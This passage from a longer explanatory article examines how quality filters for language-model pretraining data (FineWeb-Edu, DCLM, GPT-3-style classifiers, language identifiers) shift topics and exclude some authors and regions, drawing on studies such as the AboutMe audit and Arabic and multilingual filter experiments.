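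| Entertainment | 0.2 | 1.1 | News Article | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Games | 0.2 | 1.5 | Comment Section | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sports & Fitness | 0.2 | 0.5 | Product Page | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Adult | 0.0 | 1.2 | User Review | 0.1 | 0.7 |

FineWeb-Edu's filter changes the mix of topics more, roughly in the direction its prompt would suggest. It removes almost everything labelled Adult. FineWeb's developers saw a similar pattern when they clustered text samples from before and after filtering. Education, history and politics became more common, while business, entertainment and travel became less common.

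DCLM's filter cuts the share of news articles by more than half, which fits the suggestion that it misjudges them. But it nearly triples the share of creative writing and doubles that of transcripts, so it doesn't penalize all text outside the question-and-answer format. It also raises the share of text about politics, presumably by keeping more political essays and arguments and fewer news reports.

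### Copying only the proportions

Wettig and colleagues tested how much of the filters' benefit comes from these shifts. They copied only the proportions of topics and formats that each filter produced, and chose pages at random within each topic and format. They then trained billion-parameter models on the resulting datasets and tested them on the same nine benchmarks as before.

| Training text | Average of nine tests (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity on the unfiltered corpus |
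|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 51.6 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 54.2 | 34.3 | 14.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu's proportions, random pages | 53.8 | 33.2 | 12.9 |
| DCLM's filter | 55.1 | 33.4 | 14.0 |
| DCLM's proportions, random pages | 52.8 | 32.0 | 12.5 |

Copying both the topic and format proportions recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of DCLM's. For FineWeb-Edu, copying the topic proportions alone recovered 29%, and copying the format proportions alone recovered 33%. For DCLM, the figures were 9% and 16%.

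A developer could therefore get most of FineWeb-Edu's measured benefit by knowing only what kind of page each one is, without being able to tell a good physics article from a bad one. The 84% figure is imprecise because the whole gain is 2.6 points, so half a point of noise in the score for the copied proportions would move it by about 19 percentage points. The difference between the two filters is probably large enough to remain despite this noise.

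The last column shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step. Both filters led to much higher perplexity on ordinary web pages, and copying the proportions accounts for less than a third of that increase. FineWeb-Edu's selection within each topic therefore changes the training text a great deal, even though it adds little to the average benchmark score.

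### MMLU up, HellaSwag down

The average also includes tests on which accuracy fell. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised accuracy on MMLU's exam questions from 30.3% to 34.3%, but lowered it on HellaSwag's everyday scenes (57.5% to 56.0%) and on tests of physical common sense (71.3% to 69.9%) and social situations (49.9% to 47.9%). MMLU and HellaSwag questions each have four options, so guessing would get 25%, and the filter nearly doubled a small model's margin over guessing on MMLU. DCLM's filter raised accuracy on both MMLU (to 33.4%) and HellaSwag (to 59.0%).

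FineWeb's developers chose the threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance between scores on knowledge and reasoning tests and scores on others like HellaSwag.

The filter's cuts to sports, social life, and home and hobbies are a plausible cause of the loss. Many HellaSwag questions come from how-to articles and descriptions of videos, and the mixture Wettig and colleagues fitted to HellaSwag raised the shares of all three topics. But they report only MMLU and the average for the copied proportions, so it's not certain that the topics caused the drop.

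*The FineWeb Datasets* gives better evidence about subjects. It compares how well models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu predict Wikipedia articles, measured by perplexity (lower is better). Because all the articles are from Wikipedia, differences between subjects can't be due to one model being better at predicting Wikipedia's style in general.

| Wikipedia articles about | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
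|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Natural and physical sciences | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| Religion and belief systems | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Human medicine | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| Sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting informal text such as Reddit posts and tweets, including those in African American English, and even encyclopedia articles about sport and entertainment. For sport and entertainment, the model changed in the same direction as the corpus. Medicine is an exception, since the filter more than doubled the share of health pages in the other corpus. The developers chose not to remove test articles from the training data, so part of each difference may come from articles that one model had already seen.

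### Discarding poor text

About two-thirds of DCLM's gain comes from choosing between pages of the same topic and format. Nait Saada and colleagues, whose study of such filters at Apple first appeared in October 2025 and then at the conference ICML 2026, argue that these filters work mainly by discarding poor text. They trained their own classifiers with several reference sets, including the pair DCLM uses. (They didn't study filters like FineWeb-Edu's, which learn from grades.)

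To explain why strict filtering can make a model worse at predicting the reference text, they sorted one reference set into ten groups by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. The filter shifted the training data towards the part of the reference set that least resembled ordinary web text, and away from the rest.

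Importance sampling picks web pages so that the selection as a whole matches a reference set. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, importance sampling produced models that predicted the reference text better than the classifier's models did but scored worse on benchmarks. If resemblance to the reference set were what improved benchmark scores, the importance sampling models should have scored higher.

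Another experiment used the top 20% of the web by OpenOrca score as a new reference set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. A model trained on the top 1% chosen by a second classifier, which was trained to recognize the new set, reached 53.8%. So the filter did more than make up for a shortage of reference text.

This is good evidence against the idea that resemblance explains the gains. The evidence that the discarded text is bad is more indirect, since it relies on the web containing a lot of noise. Nait Saada and colleagues tested the scores in another way, by proposing a minimum that any measure of quality should meet. Text A is cleaner than text B if

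L(A, B) ≤ L(B, B),

where L(A, B) is the prediction error on B of a model trained on A. In other words, training on the cleaner text should be at least as good a way to learn the dirty text as training on the dirty text itself. (With perfect training this could never beat learning from B directly, so any advantage comes from clean text being easier to learn from.)

When Nait Saada and colleagues made text worse by shuffling the words in a growing share of documents, the inequality mostly held. It did not hold consistently when they ranked text by the classifier's score. Text from the middle of the ranking was cleaner by this definition than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, perhaps because it was more varied. This fits their advice to use these filters to remove bad text rather than to find a small set of excellent pages. In their plain-language summary for ICML, they conclude that current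 filters may not measure quality as directly as people assume.

### Document length as a false signal

OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the same study found that the classifier trained on them gave higher scores to short text, although length has nothing to do with quality. Restricting the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove this effect. It disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues chose ordinary web pages for the comparison that were as short as the reference documents.

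The classifier learns any feature that distinguishes the two sets of training text, including length if one set is shorter. Once the lengths match, length no longer helps it tell the sets apart. A classifier trained with another reference set, KnowledgePile, showed no preference for short text, so the problem depends on the reference set. DCLM's positive examples are also mostly answers to questions, but the study doesn't establish that DCLM's released filter prefers short text.

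A developer could control for topic in the same way, by choosing negative examples with the same mixture of topics as the reference set. The classifier would then gain little from learning to recognize science. This would be an improvement only if the preference for science was a mistake.

### Is a preference for some topics an error?

One view is that favoring some topics is not an error, because quality means usefulness. No developer can train on everything, and a page about photosynthesis may teach a model more than a page of tennis results. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next-best open corpus needed about 300 billion. On this view, a filter that treated all subjects equally would waste computing power, and the higher share of science shows that the filter is working.

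But somebody has to choose the tests, and that choice decides which subjects count as useful. Wettig and colleagues found that their data mixtures for MMLU and HellaSwag moved science and sport in opposite directions, and concluded that "data quality" depends on the task. Nait Saada and colleagues found that no reference set gave the best results on every benchmark.

FineWeb-Edu's prompt favors material suited to schoolchildren, and in the developers' own comparison its largest reported gain was on ARC, a set of school science questions, where accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. Because ARC tests much the same kind of knowledge that the prompt favors, this gain isn't evidence that the prompt was the right definition of quality.

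The usefulness view also makes it hard to call anything an error, because even a preference for short pages would count as quality if it raised a benchmark score. It makes more sense to judge each filter by its developers' stated purpose. FineWeb-Edu's developers set out to find educational pages, so a low score for a football report is correct. The score becomes misleading when another developer uses it as a general measure of quality to remove spam and bad writing, and also cuts sport's share of the corpus by four-fifths. Giving pages higher scores for Wikipedia's style is harder to justify, since the aim was to find educational content.

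Replacing FineWeb-Edu's topic proportions does not lower benchmark scores, which suggests that those proportions were not the most useful ones, at least for benchmark performance.

### Separate thresholds for each topic

Wettig and colleagues replaced the proportions by giving each combination of topic and format its own threshold. They set a token target for each combination, using the mixture fitted to both MMLU and HellaSwag, and then took the highest-scoring pages within it until they reached that target. A page about football is therefore ranked only against other sports pages of the same format.

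Judging from each topic's share of the corpus before and after filtering, FineWeb-Edu's filter with a single threshold keeps about 58% of the science text, 60% of the history and 3% of the sport. Under the new mixture, it keeps about 93%, 27% and 9%.

Accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 56.0% to 62.5%, which contributed more than any other test to the two-point rise in the average score reported earlier, while MMLU was almost unchanged at 34.2%. The mixture was fitted to those two tests, but accuracy also rose on six of the other seven tests. With DCLM's filter, HellaSwag rose from 59.0% to 63.1% and MMLU from 33.4% to 33.8%. So even a developer who cares only about benchmarks has a reason not to let the quality filter set the topic proportions.

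Developers who set a separate threshold for each topic still have to decide which topics matter, but the decision is visible because they must write down a number for each topic, including sport. A developer with no preference among topics could keep the same fraction of each, which would leave their proportions unchanged.

Like Olmo 3's ranking within each topic, they depend on accurate topic labels. They also leave the other preferences in place within each topic. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 subjects and found that rewriting them in Wikipedia's style raised the average score in every subject. A sports page written like an encyclopedia entry would still outrank an equally informative one written by a fan.

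### Grading clusters of pages

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, Google, January 2026) proposes replacing the small classifier with a large model that grades samples of documents. The method organizes the documents into a tree of clusters, with similar texts on the same branch. Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades a random sample of up to 100 documents from a cluster. If the average grade is high enough, the method keeps the whole cluster, and if it is low enough, the method discards it. Otherwise, it splits the cluster into its branches and repeats the process on each. The large model grades fewer than 10% of the texts, because a cluster of similar pages needs few grades.

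The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the method discards clusters that average α or less, and it ends with K clusters after grading N documents in each cluster it examines. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average quality of everything discarded is at most

α + √(log(1.3K/δ) / N).

This limit is loose in practice. With 1,000 clusters, 100 samples and 95% confidence, the square root, which is the margin of error, is about 0.32. For FineWeb-Edu's prompt, the researchers set the thresholds for discarding and keeping at 0.1 and 0.2, so the margin of error is about three times the gap between them. In their experiments they used a less cautious statistical method, for which the guarantee doesn't hold.

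The models had 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and were trained on filtered text from three web corpora. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percent, relative to models trained on unfiltered text.

| Filter | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 0.0 | +11.0 | −0.6 |
| Tree, FineWeb-Edu's prompt | +2.4 | +14.0 | +4.5 |
| Tree, general prompt | +3.8 | +10.3 | +1.5 |

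The tree did better than the classifier with the same prompt, though for the largest model the two performed about the same across all eight tests. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because the grades came from different models, Gemini for the tree and Llama for the classifier. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also did not raise MMLU scores in this study, as it had in the two earlier ones. The researchers attribute this to differences in the models and the amount of training.

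The two prompts make a cleaner comparison because they define quality differently but use the same method and grader. The general prompt defines quality as teaching language and common sense, and it helped more on HellaSwag and less on MMLU than the other prompt did.

The method can still favor some topics, and it could even strengthen the effect, because clusters of similar text tend to follow topics. If a cluster of match reports had a low average, the method would remove all of it, including any good explanation of how a curveball works. A classifier would score that page separately. The researchers don't report how the method changes the proportions of topics, though they suggest that later versions could require the selected pages to be diverse.

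## Which people's websites are kept: the AboutMe audit

People write about their own jobs, interests and home towns, so a filter that favors certain subjects will also favor certain people. This is hard to measure because most web pages carry no reliable information about their authors. One group of researchers studied school newspapers, whose authors live near a known address. Another used pages where website owners describe themselves.

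### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 from its published description and tested the copy. Like DCLM's filter, it scores a page from 0 to 1 by its resemblance to a reference set, here made up of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts. On held-out text, the copy distinguished reference documents from random Common Crawl pages with 91.7% accuracy. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores instead of setting a fixed threshold, so a low score made a page less likely to enter the corpus but didn't rule it out.

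The researchers scored 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high schools published between 2010 and 2019, and matched the schools to census data for their ZIP codes and counties. A chatty interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, while a report on Nike's ad campaign with the football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

Larger schools and schools in urban, educated and wealthy areas had higher average scores. Each effect was small. In a regression on 968 schools, a one-point higher average score was associated with 14 percentage points more urban population, 17 percentage points more adults with degrees, a doubling of home values or a quadrupling of school size. But these advantages often occur together. By these estimates, a school with 2,000 students in a wholly urban county, where 65% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would average about 15 points more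 than a school with 250 students in a wholly rural county, where 15% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

The evidence is better for the overall pattern than for any single cause. When the researchers added the Republican share of the vote to the regression, home values and rural location stopped being significant, because all three vary together. Adding the racial make-up of each school changed little, except that home values again lost significance. The factors in the main regression explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

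Subject matter had much larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. The regression on schools didn't control for topic, so rural students may have scored lower partly because they wrote about different things. Their writing is missing from the corpus either way, but separate thresholds for each topic would help only if the cause is subject matter rather than style.

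### Other measures of good writing

A low score might simply mean that an article is badly written, so Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three kinds of human judgement.

They scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site had classed as factually reliable or unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups. A made-up story about Germany starving its unvaccinated residents scored 0.93. They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a guided group averaged 0.05. Among books, Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

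The news result is unsurprising, since a false story can use the same words as a true one. The essay result is harder to justify, because the essays come from one exam with one marking scheme. If the filter measured writing quality, its scores should not depend much on which question a student answered.

### How AboutMe identifies a website's owner

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied 10.3 million websites that Common Crawl visited between 2020 and 2023. They looked for sites with a page whose address contained a term such as "about-me", "about-us" or "bio", and used that page to work out who ran the site. They then picked another page at random from each site and ran it through the filters.

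Software grouped the self-descriptions into 50 topics by similarity of vocabulary. The researchers named each topic after its most typical words, such as "news, media" or "service, cleaning". A classifier that used pronouns and personal names labelled about three-quarters of the sites as belonging to organizations and the rest to individuals. On the individuals' pages, a language model trained on hand-labelled sentences identified the roles people claimed for themselves, such as attorney, quilter or mom. It found at least one role on 78% of these pages. Both tools had F1 scores of about 0.9.

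To infer a site's country, a program called Mordecai3 found the place names in the site's self-description and looked them up in a geographic database. It used the surrounding words to choose between places with the same name, such as Alexandria, Virginia, and Alexandria, Egypt. The site's label was the country its description mentioned most often. This method labeled 63% of sites, whereas country-specific web addresses such as .uk would have covered only 10%.

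Lucy and colleagues checked the method by hand on 200 pages and report a per-website accuracy of 91.0%, meaning the share of pages that mentioned a place in the labelled country. Only 79.5% of the sites came from that country. The method would label an Ohio furniture shop as Chinese if it named its Chinese suppliers three times and Ohio once.

So roughly one in five labelled sites may be in the wrong group. Random mistakes would make regions look more alike than they are. But misplaced sites like the furniture shop could exaggerate a difference, because they add to the Chinese group product pages that many filters score poorly.

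### The ten filters

The audit covers filters from the period of GPT-3 and Meta's first LLaMA model (2023). Lucy and colleagues rebuilt the quality classifiers with the same method and random web pages as the copy of GPT-3's classifier, changing only the reference text.

| Filter | What it measures | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 copy | Resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | GPT-3 |
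| Reddit links | Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | The Pile |
| Wikipedia citations | Resemblance to pages that Wikipedia cites | LLaMA |
| Wikipedia classifier | Resemblance to Wikipedia | Part of the reference set for GPT-3 and PaLM |
| Wikipedia perplexity | How well a simple model of Wikipedia's word sequences predicts the page | CCNet |
| Gopher rules | Length, repetition, symbols and common words | Gopher |
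| fastText | Probability that the page is English | LLaMA |
| CLD2 | Probability that the page is English | The Pile |
| CLD3 | Probability that the page is English | Multilingual C4 |
| langdetect | Probability that the page is English | C4 |

Lucy and colleagues tried two thresholds for most filters because developers have used different ones. The strict threshold kept the top 10% of pages, and the lenient one removed the bottom 10%. CLD2 and langdetect gave so many pages the same score that the lenient threshold removed 5.2% and 8.7%, respectively. The Gopher rules, at their published settings, removed about 28%.

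### Topics and occupations

The table shows results for the GPT-3 copy, in percent.

| Topic or role | Kept by strict threshold | Topic or role | Removed by lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 10 | All sites | 10 |
| News, media | 27 | Home, homes | 21 |
| Film, production | 24 | Real estate | 18 |
| Research, university | 22 | Service, cleaning | 18 |
| Correspondents | 38 | Home inspectors | 33 |
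| Game developers | 37 | Realtors | 24 |
| Historians | 34 | Home stagers | 21 |

The effect on the corpus depends largely on how strict the threshold is, as in the invented example of the small group. The strict threshold raised the share of news and media sites from 1.4% to 3.8%. The lenient threshold removed sites about homes at twice the average rate, but their share fell only from 1.7% to 1.5%.

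Some groups had more than their share of both very high and very low scores. For example, in a topic made up largely of personal blogs, the strict threshold kept 16% of sites and the lenient threshold removed 16%.

Whose pages were kept depended on the reference text. With pages linked from Reddit as the reference, the strict threshold kept 35% of data scientists' pages. With Wikipedia as the reference, it kept 33% of sopranos' pages and 31% of composers'. With pages that Wikipedia cites, the lenient threshold removed 25% of quilters' pages.

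A filter's method also affected how it ranked topics. The Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia perplexity filter use the same reference text, but the correlation between their rankings of the 50 topics was only 0.38. The perplexity filter's ranking correlated much more strongly (0.86) with that of fastText, which is meant to detect English.

Fashion sites lost the largest share of pages to the Gopher rules, at 47%, compared with 19% for law firms. A third of the fashion pages failed the length rule, which requires at least 50 words. Lucy and colleagues read samples from heavily filtered topics and found many pages that listed products or their specifications and probably relied on pictures. Removing such pages may do little harm to a text-only model.

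Nobody graded the removed pages, so the study can't show which ones were useful. A home inspector's site might contain only a phone number and a list of towns, or it might explain how to find the source of a damp patch.

Some evidence suggests that the filters penalize a page's subject itself. For most filters, pages by people in high-scoring roles scored even higher when they used more of the vocabulary of that work, while pages by people in low-scoring roles scored no higher, or scored lower, when they did the same. If a home inspector's pages scored badly only because they contained too little about home inspection, we would expect pages with more of it to score higher.

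The five model-based quality filters tended to give higher scores to occupations that Americans rate as more prestigious. The correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.23, so prestige accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in scores between occupations. Pay correlated significantly with the results of only two filters, Wikipedia perplexity and the Gopher rules, at about 0.21.

### Individuals and organizations

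Lucy and colleagues expected organizations' pages to pass the filters more often than individuals' pages, because organizations can afford professional editing. Instead, the copy of GPT-3's classifier, at its strict threshold, kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organizations'. The Gopher rules removed 26% of individuals' pages and 28% of organizations'.

Organizations dominate low-scoring topics such as online shopping, but this explains only part of the gap. Within most topics, individuals still scored higher on every filter that uses a model except the one based on Wikipedia's citations. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and to contain fewer of the common English words that the Gopher rules check for.

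This is good evidence that filters don't simply reward polished institutional writing, but it doesn't show that they treat informal writing well. Many of the organizations are businesses with something to sell, and a blog can score higher than a product catalogue even when the filter lowers the blog's score for using "I".

### English pages that score as non-English

Language identification provides clearer evidence of classifier error because people usually disagree less about whether a home inspector's page is in English than about whether it belongs in a corpus.

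CLD2 removed pages linked to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages linked to Northern Europe. Lucy and colleagues examined paragraphs that the language tools had labelled as non-English and found that some were in English but contained names of products, people or places from outside the English-speaking world. Short pages give a classifier little other text to use, and doubling a page's length raised its fastText score by about 0.2 standard deviations.

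Other pages did mix languages, either by switching between them or by giving the same content in English and in translation. Removing a half-Chinese page from an English corpus is defensible, but it also discards the English half. A developer could avoid this by labelling each paragraph separately. Lucy and colleagues don't report how often each cause occurred, so it's unclear how many removals were outright mistakes.

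One filter can remove pages that another favors. The Wikipedia classifier favored sopranos' pages, but at the lenient threshold CLD3 removed 19% of them and fastText 14%, perhaps because the pages list arias in Italian and German. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, whereas a real pipeline applies several in a row.

The 2.4-fold difference in removal rates would change a corpus less than the figure suggests. If CLD2 removed 5% of the Northern European pages and 12% of the Eastern Asian ones, it would keep 95% and 88%, so the amount of Eastern Asian text would fall by only about 7% relative to Northern European text. The test was also stricter than the filter's actual use. It removed pages scoring below 0.99, while The Pile's developers set the threshold at 0.50, and the study doesn't give the regional gap at 0.50.

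The study probably misses some of the worst cases. It included only pages that fastText had scored above 0.5 for English, so it left out English pages that fastText badly misjudged.

The choice of language identification tool makes a large difference. *Sorting the Babble in Babel* (2025) tested several on records from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works. Depending on the text supplied, fastText found 85 to 90% of the English records, while CLD3 found 55 to 71%. These records also contain many names and technical terms, though they are not typical web pages. The training text may matter too, since fastText's identifier was trained mainly on Wikipedia, according to *DIVERS-Bench* (2025).

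### Place compared with topic

The topics of Eastern Asia's websites could explain their low scores. In AboutMe, 29% of these sites fall under a topic about manufacturing equipment, compared with 2.4% of all sites, and many filters give that topic low scores. Lucy and colleagues therefore ran regressions that estimated the effects of topic, region, length and type of owner together.

The table compares two gaps, in standard deviations of each filter's score. The topic gap is the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring topics. The place gap is how much higher an American page is predicted to score than an Asian page with the same topic, length and type of owner. This prediction combines the regression's estimates for continents and for five mainly English-speaking countries.

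| Filter | Topic gap | Place gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 copy | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Reddit links | 1.16 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| fastText | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| CLD3 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| CLD2 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Topic mattered far more than place for the quality classifiers, and the GPT-3 copy scored American pages slightly lower than comparable Asian ones. Place mattered more for language identification than for the quality classifiers, and with CLD2 it mattered as much as topic. A developer who wants to keep more English text from Asia should therefore start with the language filter.

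These effects are all averages over very mixed groups. The regression explains 12% of the variation in the GPT-3 copy's scores and less than 1% of the variation in CLD2's, so a site's topic and country poorly predict what will happen to any one page.

Lucy and colleagues also tested whether pages from richer countries scored higher. They found weak correlations with national income for three filters, but no significant relationship remained when they excluded China, which has a very large economy and low scores.

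This doesn't contradict the school newspaper study, which compared richer and poorer places within one country. AboutMe covers only websites in English, and in many countries the people who run them are not typical of the population. The most common topic among North African sites, for example, is travel and tours, and their owners may be writing mainly for foreign visitors.

### Effects on models

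Neither Lucy and colleagues nor Gururangan and colleagues trained language models on the pages that the filters kept. Their work shows that filters can change whose writing a corpus contains, but not whether a model trained on the result would know less about home inspection or understand Indian English less well. Gururangan and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao (2021) in which very strict use of a GPT-3-style filter made a model worse at various tasks, but that is evidence about general performance, not about any group of people.

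Lucy and colleagues also point out that removing a site doesn't always harm its owner. Some people don't want models trained on their work, because of copyright or because they never gave permission.

### Newer filters

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the AboutMe audit on the quality filters developers used in 2025 and 2026. A May 2026 review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still relies on the school newspaper study and AboutMe to describe whom quality filters exclude.

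Several later projects partly overlap with the AboutMe audit. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* applies classifiers, including those from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, to unfiltered pages, but it groups the pages by website and language rather than by who runs the site. It found that about half of the variation in scores is between websites, so a filter that scores one page of a home inspector's site poorly will tend to score the site's other pages poorly too.

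*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) uses web addresses to assign a region to 26% of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2. Because these documents had already passed the filters, the labels can't show which regions lost the most text. Other audits examine dialect or the people a text mentions. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tests 16 filters on African American Language, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studies filters for harmful content.

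Some of AboutMe's results still apply directly, because developers kept using the same tools. FineWeb's pipeline includes both fastText and the Gopher rules, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a corpus built from FineWeb. FineWeb's threshold for English, 0.65, is close to the 0.68 at which AboutMe's lenient test removed a tenth of the pages.

The occupational results are less likely to carry over, since they changed whenever the reference text did. FineWeb-Edu's preference for history and science suggests that it would score historians' pages high and sports coaches' pages low, but this is a guess. It could be tested, because Lucy and colleagues released their dataset. The pages they ran through the filters contain about 3.5 billion words, so the test would take little computing power by the standards of pretraining.

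## Quality filters outside American English

AboutMe covers only pages in English. A developer who wants a quality filter for Arabic or Danish has to find new examples of good and bad text. A classifier trained on the wrong examples can look accurate and still reject nearly every good page.

### Two Arabic classifiers with an F1 score of zero

*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, an October 2025 report on building an Arabic language model, describes three fastText classifiers trained to separate good Arabic text from bad. Classifier A used Wikipedia articles as good examples and Common Crawl's ready-made text as bad ones. Classifier B used the same kind of bad text but added two other curated collections to the good examples. Classifier C used Wikipedia and the Arabic part of FineWeb2 as good examples, and raw pages that the developers had extracted from HTML as bad ones.

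Human annotators then labelled 100 pages as good or bad by majority vote. Half were ready-made text, which often includes menus and adverts, and a more careful tool had extracted the other half from the HTML.

| Classifier | Ready-made text: accuracy | F1 | Extracted text: accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 0 | 58% | 0.16 |
| B | 92% | 0 | 70% | 0.55 |
| C | 56% | 0.21 | 92% | 0.92 |

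F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2k / (2k + m + n),

where k is the number of good pages kept, m the number of bad pages wrongly kept and n the number of good pages wrongly removed. It is low if either precision or recall is low. A classifier with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55. Bad pages that the classifier correctly removes don't appear in the formula, so it gets no credit for them.

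Accuracy gives credit for rejecting bad pages, so when good pages are rare, a classifier can score well without finding any of them. The published scores fit only one set of counts, in which 3 of the 50 ready-made pages were good. Classifier A rejected all 50 and was right about 47, for an accuracy of 94%. Classifier B also rejected the three good pages and wrongly kept one bad page. Classifier C kept all three good pages, but also 22 of the 47 bad ones.

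Three pages are too few to prove much, because a classifier that finds half of all good pages would still miss three in a row one time in eight. The extracted text is better evidence because 23 of its 50 pages were good. Classifier A found 2 of them, B found 9 and C found 22.

The team retested the classifiers on 52 of the same pages, half good and half bad, so that rejecting every page would score only 50%. A's accuracy was 54%, B's was 65% and C's was 90%. With so few pages, the 95% confidence interval for C runs from about 79% to 96%. The retest also overstated C's accuracy, because it included only four of the 25 bad pages that C had wrongly kept in the full set of 100. A random choice of 26 of the 74 bad pages would have included about nine.

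The training examples probably explain the failures. A and B had learned to treat ready-made text as bad, so a good article surrounded by menus looked like their bad examples. A's only good examples were encyclopedia articles.

The team kept classifier C and built a second, educational filter by following FineWeb-Edu's recipe. They had Qwen2.5-72B, a large Alibaba model, grade 100,000 Arabic pages. When they tested the grading prompt in English and Arabic on 10,000 pages, the Arabic version produced lower grades, so the language of the instructions alone could move a page across a threshold. They chose the English prompt because Qwen followed it better.

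They then trained models with 1.23 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each. Average accuracy on ten Arabic tests was 34.0% without either filter, 34.3% with classifier C and 34.7% with the educational filter. When they later trained three models on educationally filtered text, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.35 points. C's gain is therefore within the noise, even though C agreed well with the annotators, and the educational filter's gain is only suggestive.

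### Carrying a classifier into another language

Some developers reuse English labels to filter text in other languages. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports that Martins and colleagues (2025) used translation to train a multilingual filter on FineWeb-Edu's scores. This saves work but carries over the English filter's criteria for educational text.

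Other filters use multilingual embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, even across languages. A small classifier trained on these embeddings can learn from labels in one language and score pages in another. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) tests such classifiers in 13 European languages. Classifiers trained on different sets of machine-made grades produced different distributions of scores, so a score of 3 from one may not mean the same thing as a 3 from another.

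A score threshold chosen for English may not suit other languages. *DAiSy* (2026) describes an experiment with a multilingual version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier on French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian pages. A threshold of 3 kept 1.7% of the tokens, while the original filter kept almost 9% of FineWeb's English text. The lower share could mean that educational text is rarer on the web in these languages or that the classifier underrates it, and the percentages alone can't distinguish the two.

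Messmer and her colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, avoided both problems by training a separate classifier for each language and keeping a fixed percentage of that language's pages. Their good examples were exam questions, instructions with answers, and conversations with chatbots, all available in many languages. Their bad examples were random pages from FineWeb2. The existing model XLM-RoBERTa turned the first 512 tokens of each page into an embedding, and a small neural network learned to tell the two groups apart.

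The filters were tested by training billion-parameter models on 119 billion tokens of each language. The table compares models trained on unfiltered FineWeb2 text with models trained on filtered FineWeb2 text.

| Language | Pages kept | Exam questions | Largest fall on any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10% | 30.1% → 33.1% | None |
| German | 10% | 27.2% → 29.4% | Inference, 68.9% → 66.2% |
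| French | 10% | 27.1% → 29.0% | Factual questions, 7.1% → 4.4% |
| Arabic | 56% | 38.9% → 40.1% | Inference, 70.1% → 65.7% |
| Danish | 65% | 25.6% → 26.5% | None |

The inference test measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. For Chinese, German and French, models trained on the filtered text matched the unfiltered model's exam score with about 15% of the tokens. The examples of good text used to train the filters included questions from MMLU, the exam test for German and French, which gives the filters an advantage on that test. The method still did better than no filter after Messmer and colleagues removed text that overlapped with the tests.

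Filters trained only on Include, a collection of exam questions about general and regional knowledge, produced worse models on average than no filter. The German questions in Include come mostly from driving licence exams. Filters trained only on OpenAssistant-2, a small set of chatbot conversations, also did worse than no filter. In the largest source of training examples, the researchers discarded 37.1% of the Arabic samples because they contained markers for unreadable characters, compared with 5.5% of samples across all 20 languages they worked on.

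The filtered text released for those 20 languages contains the top 10% of pages in each. This cutoff is much stricter than the filters tested for Arabic and Danish.

### Borrowing examples from other languages

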